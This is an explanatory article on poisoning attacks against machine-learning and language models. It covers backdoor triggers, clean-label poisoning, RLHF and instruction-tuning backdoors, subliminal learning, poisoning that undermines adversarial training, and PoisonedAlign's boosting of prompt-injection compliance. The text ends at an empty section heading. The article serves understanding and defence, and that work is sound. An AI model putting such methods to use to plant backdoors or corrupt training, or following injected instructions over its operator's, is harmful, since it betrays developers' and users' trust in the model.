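# Data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks on AI models: how they work and why security controls miss them

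## What are data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial inputs?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. The harm usually appears when people use the model. Poisoning is one branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the field taxonomy and glossary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. One of its main distinctions is between attacks during training and attacks after deployment.

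### How data becomes weights

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. In a new model the weights start out random. A training program feeds the function an example, measures how far the output lies from the desired one (the loss), and nudges each weight in the direction that makes the loss smaller. After enough repetitions the outputs become useful. Put formally, training on a dataset *D* searches for the weights

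θ\* = arg min over θ of Σ L(f_θ(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in *D*,

where f_θ(x) is the model's output on the input x, y is the output that the dataset gives for x, and L is the loss.

Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, and the training formula treats every pair alike. If an attacker adds poisoned examples *D*_p to the training data, the developer's own training program minimises the loss over *D* and *D*_p together. An attacker who works only through the data therefore doesn't need to tamper with the training program or the finished model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, likewise defines the poisoned training set as the union of clean and poisoned samples.

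Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses the most data, the model learns to predict the next piece of text (a token) across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or shape its behaviour. That dataset might contain example answers written by people, or their judgements about which of two answers is better. Attackers can target either stage. Different organisations often handle collection, pretraining and fine-tuning, so a company that deploys a model may never have seen most of the data used to train it.

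### Three aims of poisoning

NIST's classes of poisoning draw on the framework of Cinà and colleagues, who sort attacks by what the attacker wants to go wrong.

An attacker may want the model to make as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this indiscriminate or availability poisoning, because a model that errs everywhere is no longer available for its purpose. In the survey's illustration, poisoned samples shift the boundary that a street-sign classifier draws between stop signs and speed limits, and it starts to label stop signs as speed limits. Vassilev and colleagues note that routine monitoring of accuracy and similar measures usually reveals such damage. At least one variant, "sponge" poisoning, slows the model's answers without affecting accuracy.

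Targeted poisoning aims to make a model give wrong outputs on a few inputs the attacker has chosen in advance, such as a malicious program that the attacker wants a malware classifier to let through. The attacker doesn't alter those inputs, and the model handles nearly everything else normally. Cinà and colleagues point out that several attacks were tuned and scored on the same test inputs, so the results don't show that the attacks would still work after even a small change, such as photographing the same object in different light. Researchers have also extended targeted poisoning from single inputs to whole subgroups of the data.

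A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be almost any feature that a model can detect. In images, Cinà and colleagues distinguish small patches, patterns blended across the whole picture, and changes with a natural meaning, such as sunglasses on a face. In text, researchers have used specific tokens, whole sentences and writing styles (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). NIST's glossary also uses the word "trojan" for a hidden malicious modification of this kind, and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would appear without the attacker's involvement and make users suspicious.

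### A backdoor as two conditions

Let f be the poisoned model, x an ordinary input, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the output that the attacker has chosen. A working backdoor then meets two conditions:

- f(x) is the normal output for x;
- f(T(x)) = t.

The attacker gains only if the model produces the chosen output on T(x), but the model must also behave normally on x, or the developer would see that it is faulty and discard it.

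Researchers measure the two conditions separately. Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs with no trigger; for a classifier, that is its accuracy on a normal test set. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. For a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to each test input and counts how often the output is t:

attack success rate = (number of test inputs x with f(T(x)) = t) / (number of test inputs).

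Suppose a poisoned classifier labels 940 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly, but when a tester adds the trigger to all 1,000, it gives the attacker's label to 970. Its clean performance is 94% and its attack success rate is 97%. An unpoisoned classifier of the same design might also score 94% on ordinary images, in which case a buyer could not detect the backdoor by measuring that accuracy.

Clean performance needs to be compared with that of the same model trained without the poison, and the attack success rate with how often an unpoisoned model produces t anyway. A 15% success rate is poor if clean models give that label to 12% of the same inputs, but striking if they never do. With language models, t is seldom one fixed string. It may be a type of behaviour, such as insecure code or a slanted summary, and a person or program then has to judge whether it occurred. Success rates from two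 papers with different behaviours and different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

### Preparation and use

A backdoor attack has two stages, which may be months apart. During training, the attacker gets poisoned examples into the data. After deployment, an input containing the trigger sets off the planted behaviour. The attacker need not be involved between the two stages.

How much control an attacker has while a model is being prepared depends on who trains it. Cinà and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first two, the developer runs the training, either building a model from scratch with data from outside sources or fine-tuning a downloaded pretrained model on such data. In the third, the developer gives a dataset to an outside firm and receives a finished model. A dishonest firm can train on whatever data it likes, and the developer will never find out what it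 used. The developer can still test the model on held-out data, which makes general damage an impractical aim because the model would fail, but a model with a backdoor can pass if it still performs well on clean data.

Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, since somebody must also put the trigger into the input. That requirement comes from research on predictive models, mostly image classifiers, where the trigger might be a white square added to a photograph. It fits language models less well, because if the trigger is a topic or a company's name, ordinary users will type it without any help from the attacker. In its chapter on generative AI, the same NIST report lists a model that gives corrupted summaries whenever a query contains a certain "trigger word or phrase" under targeted poisoning, although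 by the glossary's definition it would count equally well as a backdoor. The label matters little to a defender, because in either case tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the behaviour.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks can produce similar symptoms in a deployed model, and they leave their evidence in different places.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker crafts to make a model err or misbehave while it is in use, without changing its weights. NIST calls the classic form an adversarial example and the attack evasion. The example is often an ordinary picture with changes too faint for a person to notice. Newer forms target language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has restricted. Li and colleagues describe the attacker as seeking an unauthorised output more than a mistaken one. A prompt injection puts commands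 in untrusted material, such as a web page. The model reads that material and its operator's instructions as one stream of text, so the commands can override the instructions.

A triggered input and an adversarial input may look alike to someone who sees only the input. Cinà and colleagues distinguish them by timing. The attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger before training, but searches for an adversarial perturbation once the model exists. An adversarial input therefore exploits a weakness that training produced by accident, while a backdoor exploits one that somebody planted. The categories can overlap, because attackers can use poisoned data to plant a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the possible results of poisoning a language model. Poisoned data might also make a model generally more vulnerable to hostile inputs without planting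 a trigger.

In what NIST calls model poisoning, an attacker who controls the model's parameters changes them directly rather than through the developer's data. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send weight updates to a central server. One compromised device can send a harmful update. The result may be a backdoor that meets the same two conditions, but searching the training data would not reveal it. In practice, the boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning depends on whose perspective is used. When a supplier carries out data poisoning by training a model on poisoned examples and then publishes it, a company that downloads it receives a poisoned model with no data to inspect.

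Malware inside a model file is a separate problem. Some model files can carry code that runs on the user's computer when software opens them, and scanners look for that code. Poisoned weights contain no code, only numbers of the same kind and quantity as those in a clean model, and they cause harm through the model's outputs.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam filters were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and therefore, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), also the first to be attacked. One early filter, SpamBayes, scored each word by how often it occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, combined the scores for a message, and compared the result with two thresholds to mark the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could defeat simple filters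 by changing the wording of their messages. The filter stayed the same, so Vassilev and colleagues class this work as evasion, an early case of adversarial inputs.

Poisoning instead corrupts what the filter learns. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms from network traffic. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with messages full of words common in ordinary correspondence. After training on these messages as spam, the filter scored everyday words as suspicious and began to block legitimate mail. According to the paper's abstract, which Mason (2008) shared with the filter's developers in a mailing list post titled *interesting paper*, an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

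The abstract also mentions a "focused" version that stopped a victim from receiving one specific email. By today's definitions, this is targeted poisoning, and it came nine years before 2017, when Cinà and colleagues date the first attacks of that class. The 2006 date is not quite certain either, because Mason remarked that the 2008 attack closely resembled one in a 2004 technical report. He added that he had not seen spammers use it.

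These early attacks relied on rules of thumb that suited one system. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine is a classical classifier that separates two classes of data with a boundary. The attack moved a poisoned training point step by step towards wherever it most increased the classifier's errors on held-out data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a single poisoned sample raised the error to between 15% and 20%, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by Biggio and colleagues, describes the aim as making the classifier get as many samples wrong as possible on test data that the attacker has not altered.

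The one-sample result describes a worst case, in which the attacker knew the training data, the validation data and the settings of the learning algorithm. Biggio and colleagues argued that an attacker without the training data could gather a substitute set from the same source and transfer the attack. Computation was a harder limit. The method's central calculation grows with the cube of the number of weights, which Cinà and colleagues judge too demanding for modern networks with millions of weights.

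Neural networks changed research on both adversarial inputs and poisoning. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found efficient ways to compute adversarial inputs, and Szegedy's group showed that the image classifiers then coming into wide use were easy to fool. Poisoning took its present form in 2017, when Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing their labels was enough, without a computationally intensive search for the most damaging data point.

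## How does poisoned data teach a model to obey a trigger?

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. An image classifier learns through weight updates to connect whiskers with the label "cat", and it will learn to connect a small patch with the attacker's label in the same way if enough training examples pair the two. Cinà and colleagues describe the result as a strong correlation between the trigger and the chosen label.

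### How a rare feature becomes a cue

A classifier with a single decision to make is enough to show the steps. It decides whether an input should get the attacker's label, t, by computing a score:

s = w·x + v·z

Here x stands for the input's ordinary features and w for the weights on them. The value z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and v is the weight on the trigger. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Under the usual loss for such a classifier, each training example changes v by an amount proportional to

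(y − p) × z

where y is 1 if the dataset gives the example the label t, and 0 if it gives a different label.

Before training, v is close to zero. Clean examples have z = 0, so they never change v, whatever their labels. A poisoned example has z = 1 and y = 1. Its ordinary features point to some other label, which keeps p low, so y − p is large and the update raises v. Updates keep raising v until it outweighs the ordinary features. By then p is close to 1 and y − p is close to zero, so v barely changes.

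The model still behaves normally on inputs without the trigger because v·z is zero for them, so v has no effect. The poisoned examples also damage w somewhat, since they pair the features of one class with the label of another. But the clean examples outnumber them and push w back, and the damage slows as v grows and the trigger alone comes to account for the wrong labels.

This depends on the trigger being rare in the clean data. If many clean examples contained the trigger but had other labels, training on them would lower v again. Clean examples without the trigger don't lower v, which is one reason a larger clean dataset doesn't necessarily dilute a backdoor.

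### BadNets

In a real network, nobody supplies z, so the network has to learn to detect the trigger from pixels or words. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked whether a network of ordinary design would do this while still performing its intended task. In their scenario, a customer outsources training to a dishonest firm. The firm would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger and override the answer, but the customer has fixed the design, so one network has to learn both tasks.

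Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in a corner that is dark in every normal image. In one version of the attack, the model was trained to label each triggered digit as the next digit up. The poisoned model got 0.48% of clean images wrong, against 0.50% for an unpoisoned one, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images. In another version, the model was trained to mislabel one particular digit as one other. The team tried all 90 pairs, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. They sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which a dishonest training firm can do but an attacker who only contributes data cannot.

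The second test used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a picture on the sign, about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Clean performance, all signs | Clean performance, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
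| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The yellow-square and flower models are about as accurate overall as the unpoisoned one. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, and a customer who compared each class's accuracy with that of an unpoisoned model might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but a single photograph doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

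They then tested whether a backdoor would survive retraining, this time with a trigger meant to produce any wrong label. In their scenario, a user downloads the poisoned US model, keeps its early layers, and retrains the final ones on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model retrained from an unpoisoned US model. Part of the backdoor survived, in a much weaker form. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop, of 25%, but for a version in which the researchers also changed some of the poisoned model's weights by hand.

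### Poison with correct labels

The poisoned images in BadNets had wrong labels, so a person who saw a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would notice the error. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured how easily such images could be found. They hid 100 mislabelled poisoned images among 50,000 and used a classifier trained on a small clean set to rank all the images by how badly their labels fitted. A reviewer who checked only the top 300 would have seen about 20 of the poisoned ones.

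By then researchers already knew that poisoned data could carry correct labels, which they call clean-label poisoning. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it for targeted poisoning, which makes a model misclassify one chosen test image without a trigger. When the model had to tell dogs from fish, a single correctly labelled poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker because the user retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. That layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When the user retrained all the layers, the network could fit a poisoned image by adjusting its lower-level features,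 without moving the boundary between classes. The attack then succeeded at most 60% of the time, with about 50 poisoned images.

Turner and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would work on any input with the trigger. They first added the trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This mostly failed. Even when a quarter of the images in the target class had the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

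The small classifier shows why. If an image of a bird has the label "bird", its ordinary features already bring p close to 1. Then y − p is close to zero, so v hardly moves even though the trigger reliably accompanies the label.

The attack began to work when the ordinary features of the poisoned images were harder for a classifier to read, though a person would still have agreed with the labels. The trigger then became the easiest way for the model to reduce its loss. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes, with no apparent effect on clean performance. Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the trigger from the poisoned images. The model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so it had never really learned to recognise them by their content. When every image of a class carried the trigger, the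 model relied on it completely and failed on normal images of that class.

Text classifiers appear to follow the same pattern. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, write that clean-label backdoors are generally believed to be harder to plant, because the text already fits its label. They also consider these backdoors harder to find by inspection. A reviewer is more likely to notice a hateful post labelled "not hateful" than a poisoned post with the correct label.

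### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest triggers in text are rare words and fixed phrases, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a defence against both. It also covers HiddenKiller, a backdoor whose trigger is an unusual sentence structure. The poisoned sentences are paraphrases that keep the original meaning, so no single word is out of place. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes another backdoor, triggered by text in the style of the Bible or poetry, with a reported attack success rate above 90%. Searching the data for a suspicious string would not reveal either trigger.

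A trigger can also lie in what the input means. Li and colleagues describe backdoors in models that take pictures and text together. These backdoors respond to a mismatch between the two, such as a text that gives an object the wrong colour. The picture and the text are each normal on their own, and only the combination sets off the behaviour. Li and colleagues also describe poisoning that ties one visual concept to another, so that a model shown the first writes about the second.

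The trigger also doesn't always have to match what the model saw in training. Turner and colleagues trained some models with a faint version of their trigger and then tested them with the full-strength one. Wherever the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one almost always worked. The models had evidently learned a feature that could be present to varying degrees.

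### Backdoors from pretraining, instructions and preferences

At each stage of a language model's training, poisoned data pairs the trigger with something different.

In pretraining, poisoned data pairs the trigger with the text that follows it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough, at every size, to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Gibberish is easy to measure but very simple, and a model might not learn a more complicated behaviour as easily.

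Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example requests and good answers to them. An attacker can write both the request and the answer, and so has direct control over what the model learns. In a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, around 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model write negative or broken text about a chosen entity whenever it came up, according to the summary in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a backdoor that restored unsafe behaviour after fine-tuning on roughly 50 poisoned examples, even though the answers in those examples were harmless.

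Preference data gives an attacker much less control. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest annotator can influence the comparisons, but in the last phase the language model trains on its own answers, scored by the reward model.

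Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who marked the more harmful answer as the better one whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger word. They used an open dataset of about 42,500 conversations and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. At 5% poisoning, accuracy fell to about 28%, so the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in nearly three-quarters of pairs. On prompts without the trigger, it was as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, from a single symbol to a long invented word, and all worked about equally well.

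Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the language model was much harder. It required poisoning about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, at both model sizes. With 3%, the attack worked only if the reinforcement phase ran twice as long or the poisoned data covered only one harmful topic. The single-topic attack barely spread to other topics. Rando and Tramèr think 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Their set-up assumed that the developer reused the annotators' prompts in both phases and never checked the labels.

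In return, the attacker gets a broader backdoor. With the trigger in the prompt, the final models gave harmful answers on subjects that the poisoned data had never touched, while fine-tuning on the same data without the reinforcement phase didn't have this effect. Roughly, poisoning preferences takes more effort than poisoning instructions but teaches the model something more general. The comparison is only rough because the studies used different models and behaviours, and Rando and Tramèr scored harm with another reward model on 224 prompts, not as a simple success rate.

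### Traits that the data never shows

The poisoned examples in all of these studies visibly contain both the trigger and the response, though the pairing may look innocent. Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which the trait never appears, which they called subliminal learning.

Subliminal learning arises in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the original experiment and repeat it. The teacher has some trait, such as a favourite animal, and produces material unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait. The student learns from what is left, while a control student learns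 from numbers produced by a model without the trait. When asked about its favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

The repeat experiments reproduced the effect, but only for some models and some preferences. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B named a certain politician in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers biased toward those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. A simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling one biased teacher's number lists from the control lists.

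Cloud and colleagues reported an important limit, which was that teacher and student had to share a starting model. The reason is easiest to see when the teacher differs from the starting model by only a small change in weights, Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the table of how much each output changes with each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs, under a squared-error loss, moves by

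δ = η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

δ·Δ = η Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about, and in learning to copy the numbers it may take on other things that Δ altered, such as a preference. A student with different starting weights has a different J(x), and the guarantee is gone.

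Some later experiments support this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. But transfer between different models now looks weaker rather than impossible. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many more pairings and found some transfer, usually faint, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when both models had the same origin, and 0.8 when they differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data. Same-model pairs no longer consistently showed more transfer than mixed pairs when students learned from the teacher's full set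 of probabilities instead of its finished text. Most of these models were small, and the traits were mainly animal preferences. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a poisoning attack of this kind that works whichever models produce and learn from the data.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tie it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

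Nief and colleagues also found that the student showed its new preference mainly when the conversation began with the same standing instructions as during fine-tuning. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and in 12.9% without them. The instructions acted like a backdoor trigger, though nobody had chosen them as one, because they were in every training example and the model had come to depend on them. Deliberate backdoors can also pass from teacher to student in this way, according to earlier work that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites.

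## Can poisoning weaken a model against attacks that use no planted trigger?

Experiments on image classifiers and language models show that poisoning can weaken a model even without planting a secret trigger. Adversarial inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, jailbreaks or prompt injections, succeed more often against the poisoned model than against a normal one.

A backdoor mainly serves people who know the trigger, whereas anyone who attacks the model by ordinary means can exploit a general weakness, even without knowing the model was poisoned. A general weakness is also less dependable than a backdoor, because each later attack can still fail.

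The two would look different to a tester as well. For an image classifier f, accuracy under attack is the share of test pairs (x, y) for which

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ no larger than ε,

where ε is a limit small enough that the picture still looks the same to a person. Nobody can try every possible δ, so testers run a program that searches for harmful ones, and the true figure may be lower than the one they measure. A model with a narrow backdoor can score normally on this test, although the ToxScreen study found that some backdoored language models become easier to jailbreak in general. A broadly weakened model scores worse, provided that somebody runs the test and knows what score to expect.

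### Adversarial training

An image classifier with ordinary training has almost no robustness to lose. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, trained one on CIFAR-10 that got 94% of clean images right and none under attack. Poisoning of this kind therefore matters only where a developer has worked to make a model robust, and the usual way to do that is adversarial training. Before each weight update, the training program searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss. It then trains on the changed image with the correct label:

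θ\* = arg min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

In most of these experiments ε is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. Adversarial training makes a model somewhat less accurate on clean images. In Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, it raised an unpoisoned network's accuracy under attack to 51.7%, but accuracy on clean images was 85.1%, compared with 94.6% after ordinary training.

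Adversarial training also weakens most poison. Poisoned images often differ slightly from the originals, and a model that has learned to ignore small changes tends to ignore these too. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) write in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* that targeted poison designed for ordinary training doesn't work at all against adversarial training. Other robust training methods can have the same effect. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) used poison that cut accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 93% to below 1% under ordinary training. When the developer added random noise to the training images, the same poison cut accuracy from 89% to 88%.

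### Poison that survives the defence

Wang and colleagues tried to make poison that adversarial training could not remove. They got a strong result on CIFAR-10, but an appendix shows that it depended heavily on altering all the data.

| Training images | Clean performance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered | 85.1% | 51.7% |
| All altered | 56.5% | 0.6% |
| 80% altered, 20% unaltered | 80.6% | 37.9% |
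| Only the unaltered 20% | 74.0% | 35.2% |

Poisoning every image removed the robustness that adversarial training had provided. Leaving one image in five clean restored most of it, and the model did slightly better than one trained only on that clean fifth. The poisoned images were then of little use for training but did no active harm. The poison changed each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the limit of 8 that the training was meant to resist. When Wang and colleagues doubled that limit to 16, accuracy under attack recovered to 44%, compared with 53% for a model trained the same way on clean data.

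An attacker who slips a few files into somebody else's dataset could not carry out this attack. The scenario in the paper is closer to data protection, where people alter their own photographs before posting them so that nobody can train a useful face-recognition system on them. The attack would also be a poor choice for covert sabotage, because a 29-point fall in clean performance is hard to miss. The only misleading sign was the model's accuracy during training, which was more than 95% on the attacked training images, compared with about 70% on clean data. A developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the training had gone unusually well.

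The attack by Tao and colleagues is more troubling because it raised accuracy on clean images. They again altered every training image, this time by at most 8 steps. The poisoned CIFAR-10 model scored 88% on clean images, compared with 82% for an unpoisoned one, but its accuracy under attack fell from 51% to 38%. Clean accuracy also rose and accuracy under attack fell on three other image collections. A developer who chose between the two models by clean accuracy would pick the poisoned one.

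In their explanation, one feature of an image is closely tied to its label, and many others are tied to it only faintly, each with an average signal of size η. A classifier that adds up the faint signals is accurate on clean images, but an adversary who can shift each feature by 2η can reverse them all. Adversarial training normally stops the model from relying on such features. The poison strengthens each faint signal from η to η + ε. Training against changes of size ε then cancels only the added part, so the model still relies on features that are useful on clean images but fragile under attack.

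The same reasoning suggests a defence, which is to train against changes of up to 2ε. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the poisoned version, and every adversarial version of the original lies within 2ε of it. Training against changes of up to 14/255 was enough to bring accuracy under attack back to 53%, though clean performance dropped from 88% to 80%. Clean data helped here too. When 60% of the images were unaltered, accuracy under attack was 49%, close to that of an unpoisoned model.

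A weakness can also be confined to one class. Mehra and colleagues attacked classifiers that come with a mathematical guarantee, which they get by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B under noise of strength σ, no change smaller than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. By altering correctly labelled training images of one class, Mehra and colleagues cut the average r for that class by more than 30%. The guarantee stays valid and simply covers less, so a developer who calculates it for each class could see the drop. In an average over ten classes with similar values, a 30% loss in one of them would come to only about 3%.

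Zhang and colleagues used a still narrower attack, in which altering a small share of the training images made an adversarially trained model misclassify a single chosen picture. No measure of average robustness would reveal this. In another attack, they put a small visible sticker on every training image to damage the model as a whole. They concede that developers can adapt to both attacks.

Later work on damaging whole image datasets has mostly been about data protection. Its methods are called "unlearnable examples", and *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) defines them as changing the entire training set. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) says adversarial training is still a strong countermeasure to nearly all of them. Its own method lowered the clean performance of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model only from 80.6% to 79.3% at the usual limit of 8/255. *Towards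 Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a bigger effect: clean performance under adversarial training was 74.5%, which is 21.5% below a model trained on the original images. But that model seems to have had ordinary training, in which case part of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers clean performance. These figures all measure clean performance, so they don't show whether the models became easier to attack.

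### Language models that follow injected instructions

The closest equivalent for language models is PoisonedAlign, an attack that first appeared in 2024. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, poisoned the fine-tuning data that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. The poisoned examples taught the model to prefer answers that followed an instruction inserted into the prompt over answers to the original request. The model becomes more likely to switch tasks whenever someone inserts a new instruction, without needing a particular trigger word.

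The team took 1,000 examples from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF and ORCA-DPO, and added 100 poisoned ones. They fine-tuned four open models on preference data with and without the poisoned examples, then tested them on every pairing of an original task and an injected task, drawn from seven ordinary tasks such as spam detection and summarising. Their strict score, from 0 to 1, counts an injection as successful only if the model does the injected task correctly and drops the original one.

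| Model | Strict score, HH-RLHF (clean → poisoned) | Strict score, ORCA-DPO (clean → poisoned) | General knowledge test, MMLU (clean → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.462 → 0.464 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.37 → 0.70 | 0.634 → 0.636 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.508 → 0.510 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.264 → 0.259 |

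Every model became easier to hijack, but general ability hardly changed. Scores on two further tests, of science questions and school mathematics, were also close to those of the clean models. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, was trained on example answers instead of preferences, and its strict score rose from 0.40 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.69 on the other. The poisoned examples used one style of injection, but Llama-3 also became more vulnerable to four others.

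Shao and colleagues also used a looser measure, which counted every case in which the model did the injected task correctly, whether or not it also did the original one. On that measure, Llama-3 went from 0.56 to 0.71 on ORCA-DPO, a rise of 0.15 compared with 0.33 on the strict score. The clean model was already carrying out many injected instructions alongside the original task, so much of the poison's effect was to make it abandon the original. That still matters to an attacker who wants to replace a summary completely.

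For comparison, Shao and colleagues adapted Rando and Tramèr's trigger-word backdoor to the same setting. It lowered Llama-3's strict score by 0.01, so planting a narrow backdoor did not by itself make the model easier to hijack.

The attacker in this study has a good deal of influence, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones in small fine-tuning sets. *Rapid Poison* (2026) groups PoisonedAlign with attacks that typically assume strong control over the training data. The effect varied considerably between models. Shao and colleagues suspect that models better at following instructions are more susceptible, because the poison exploits that skill.

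### Model size

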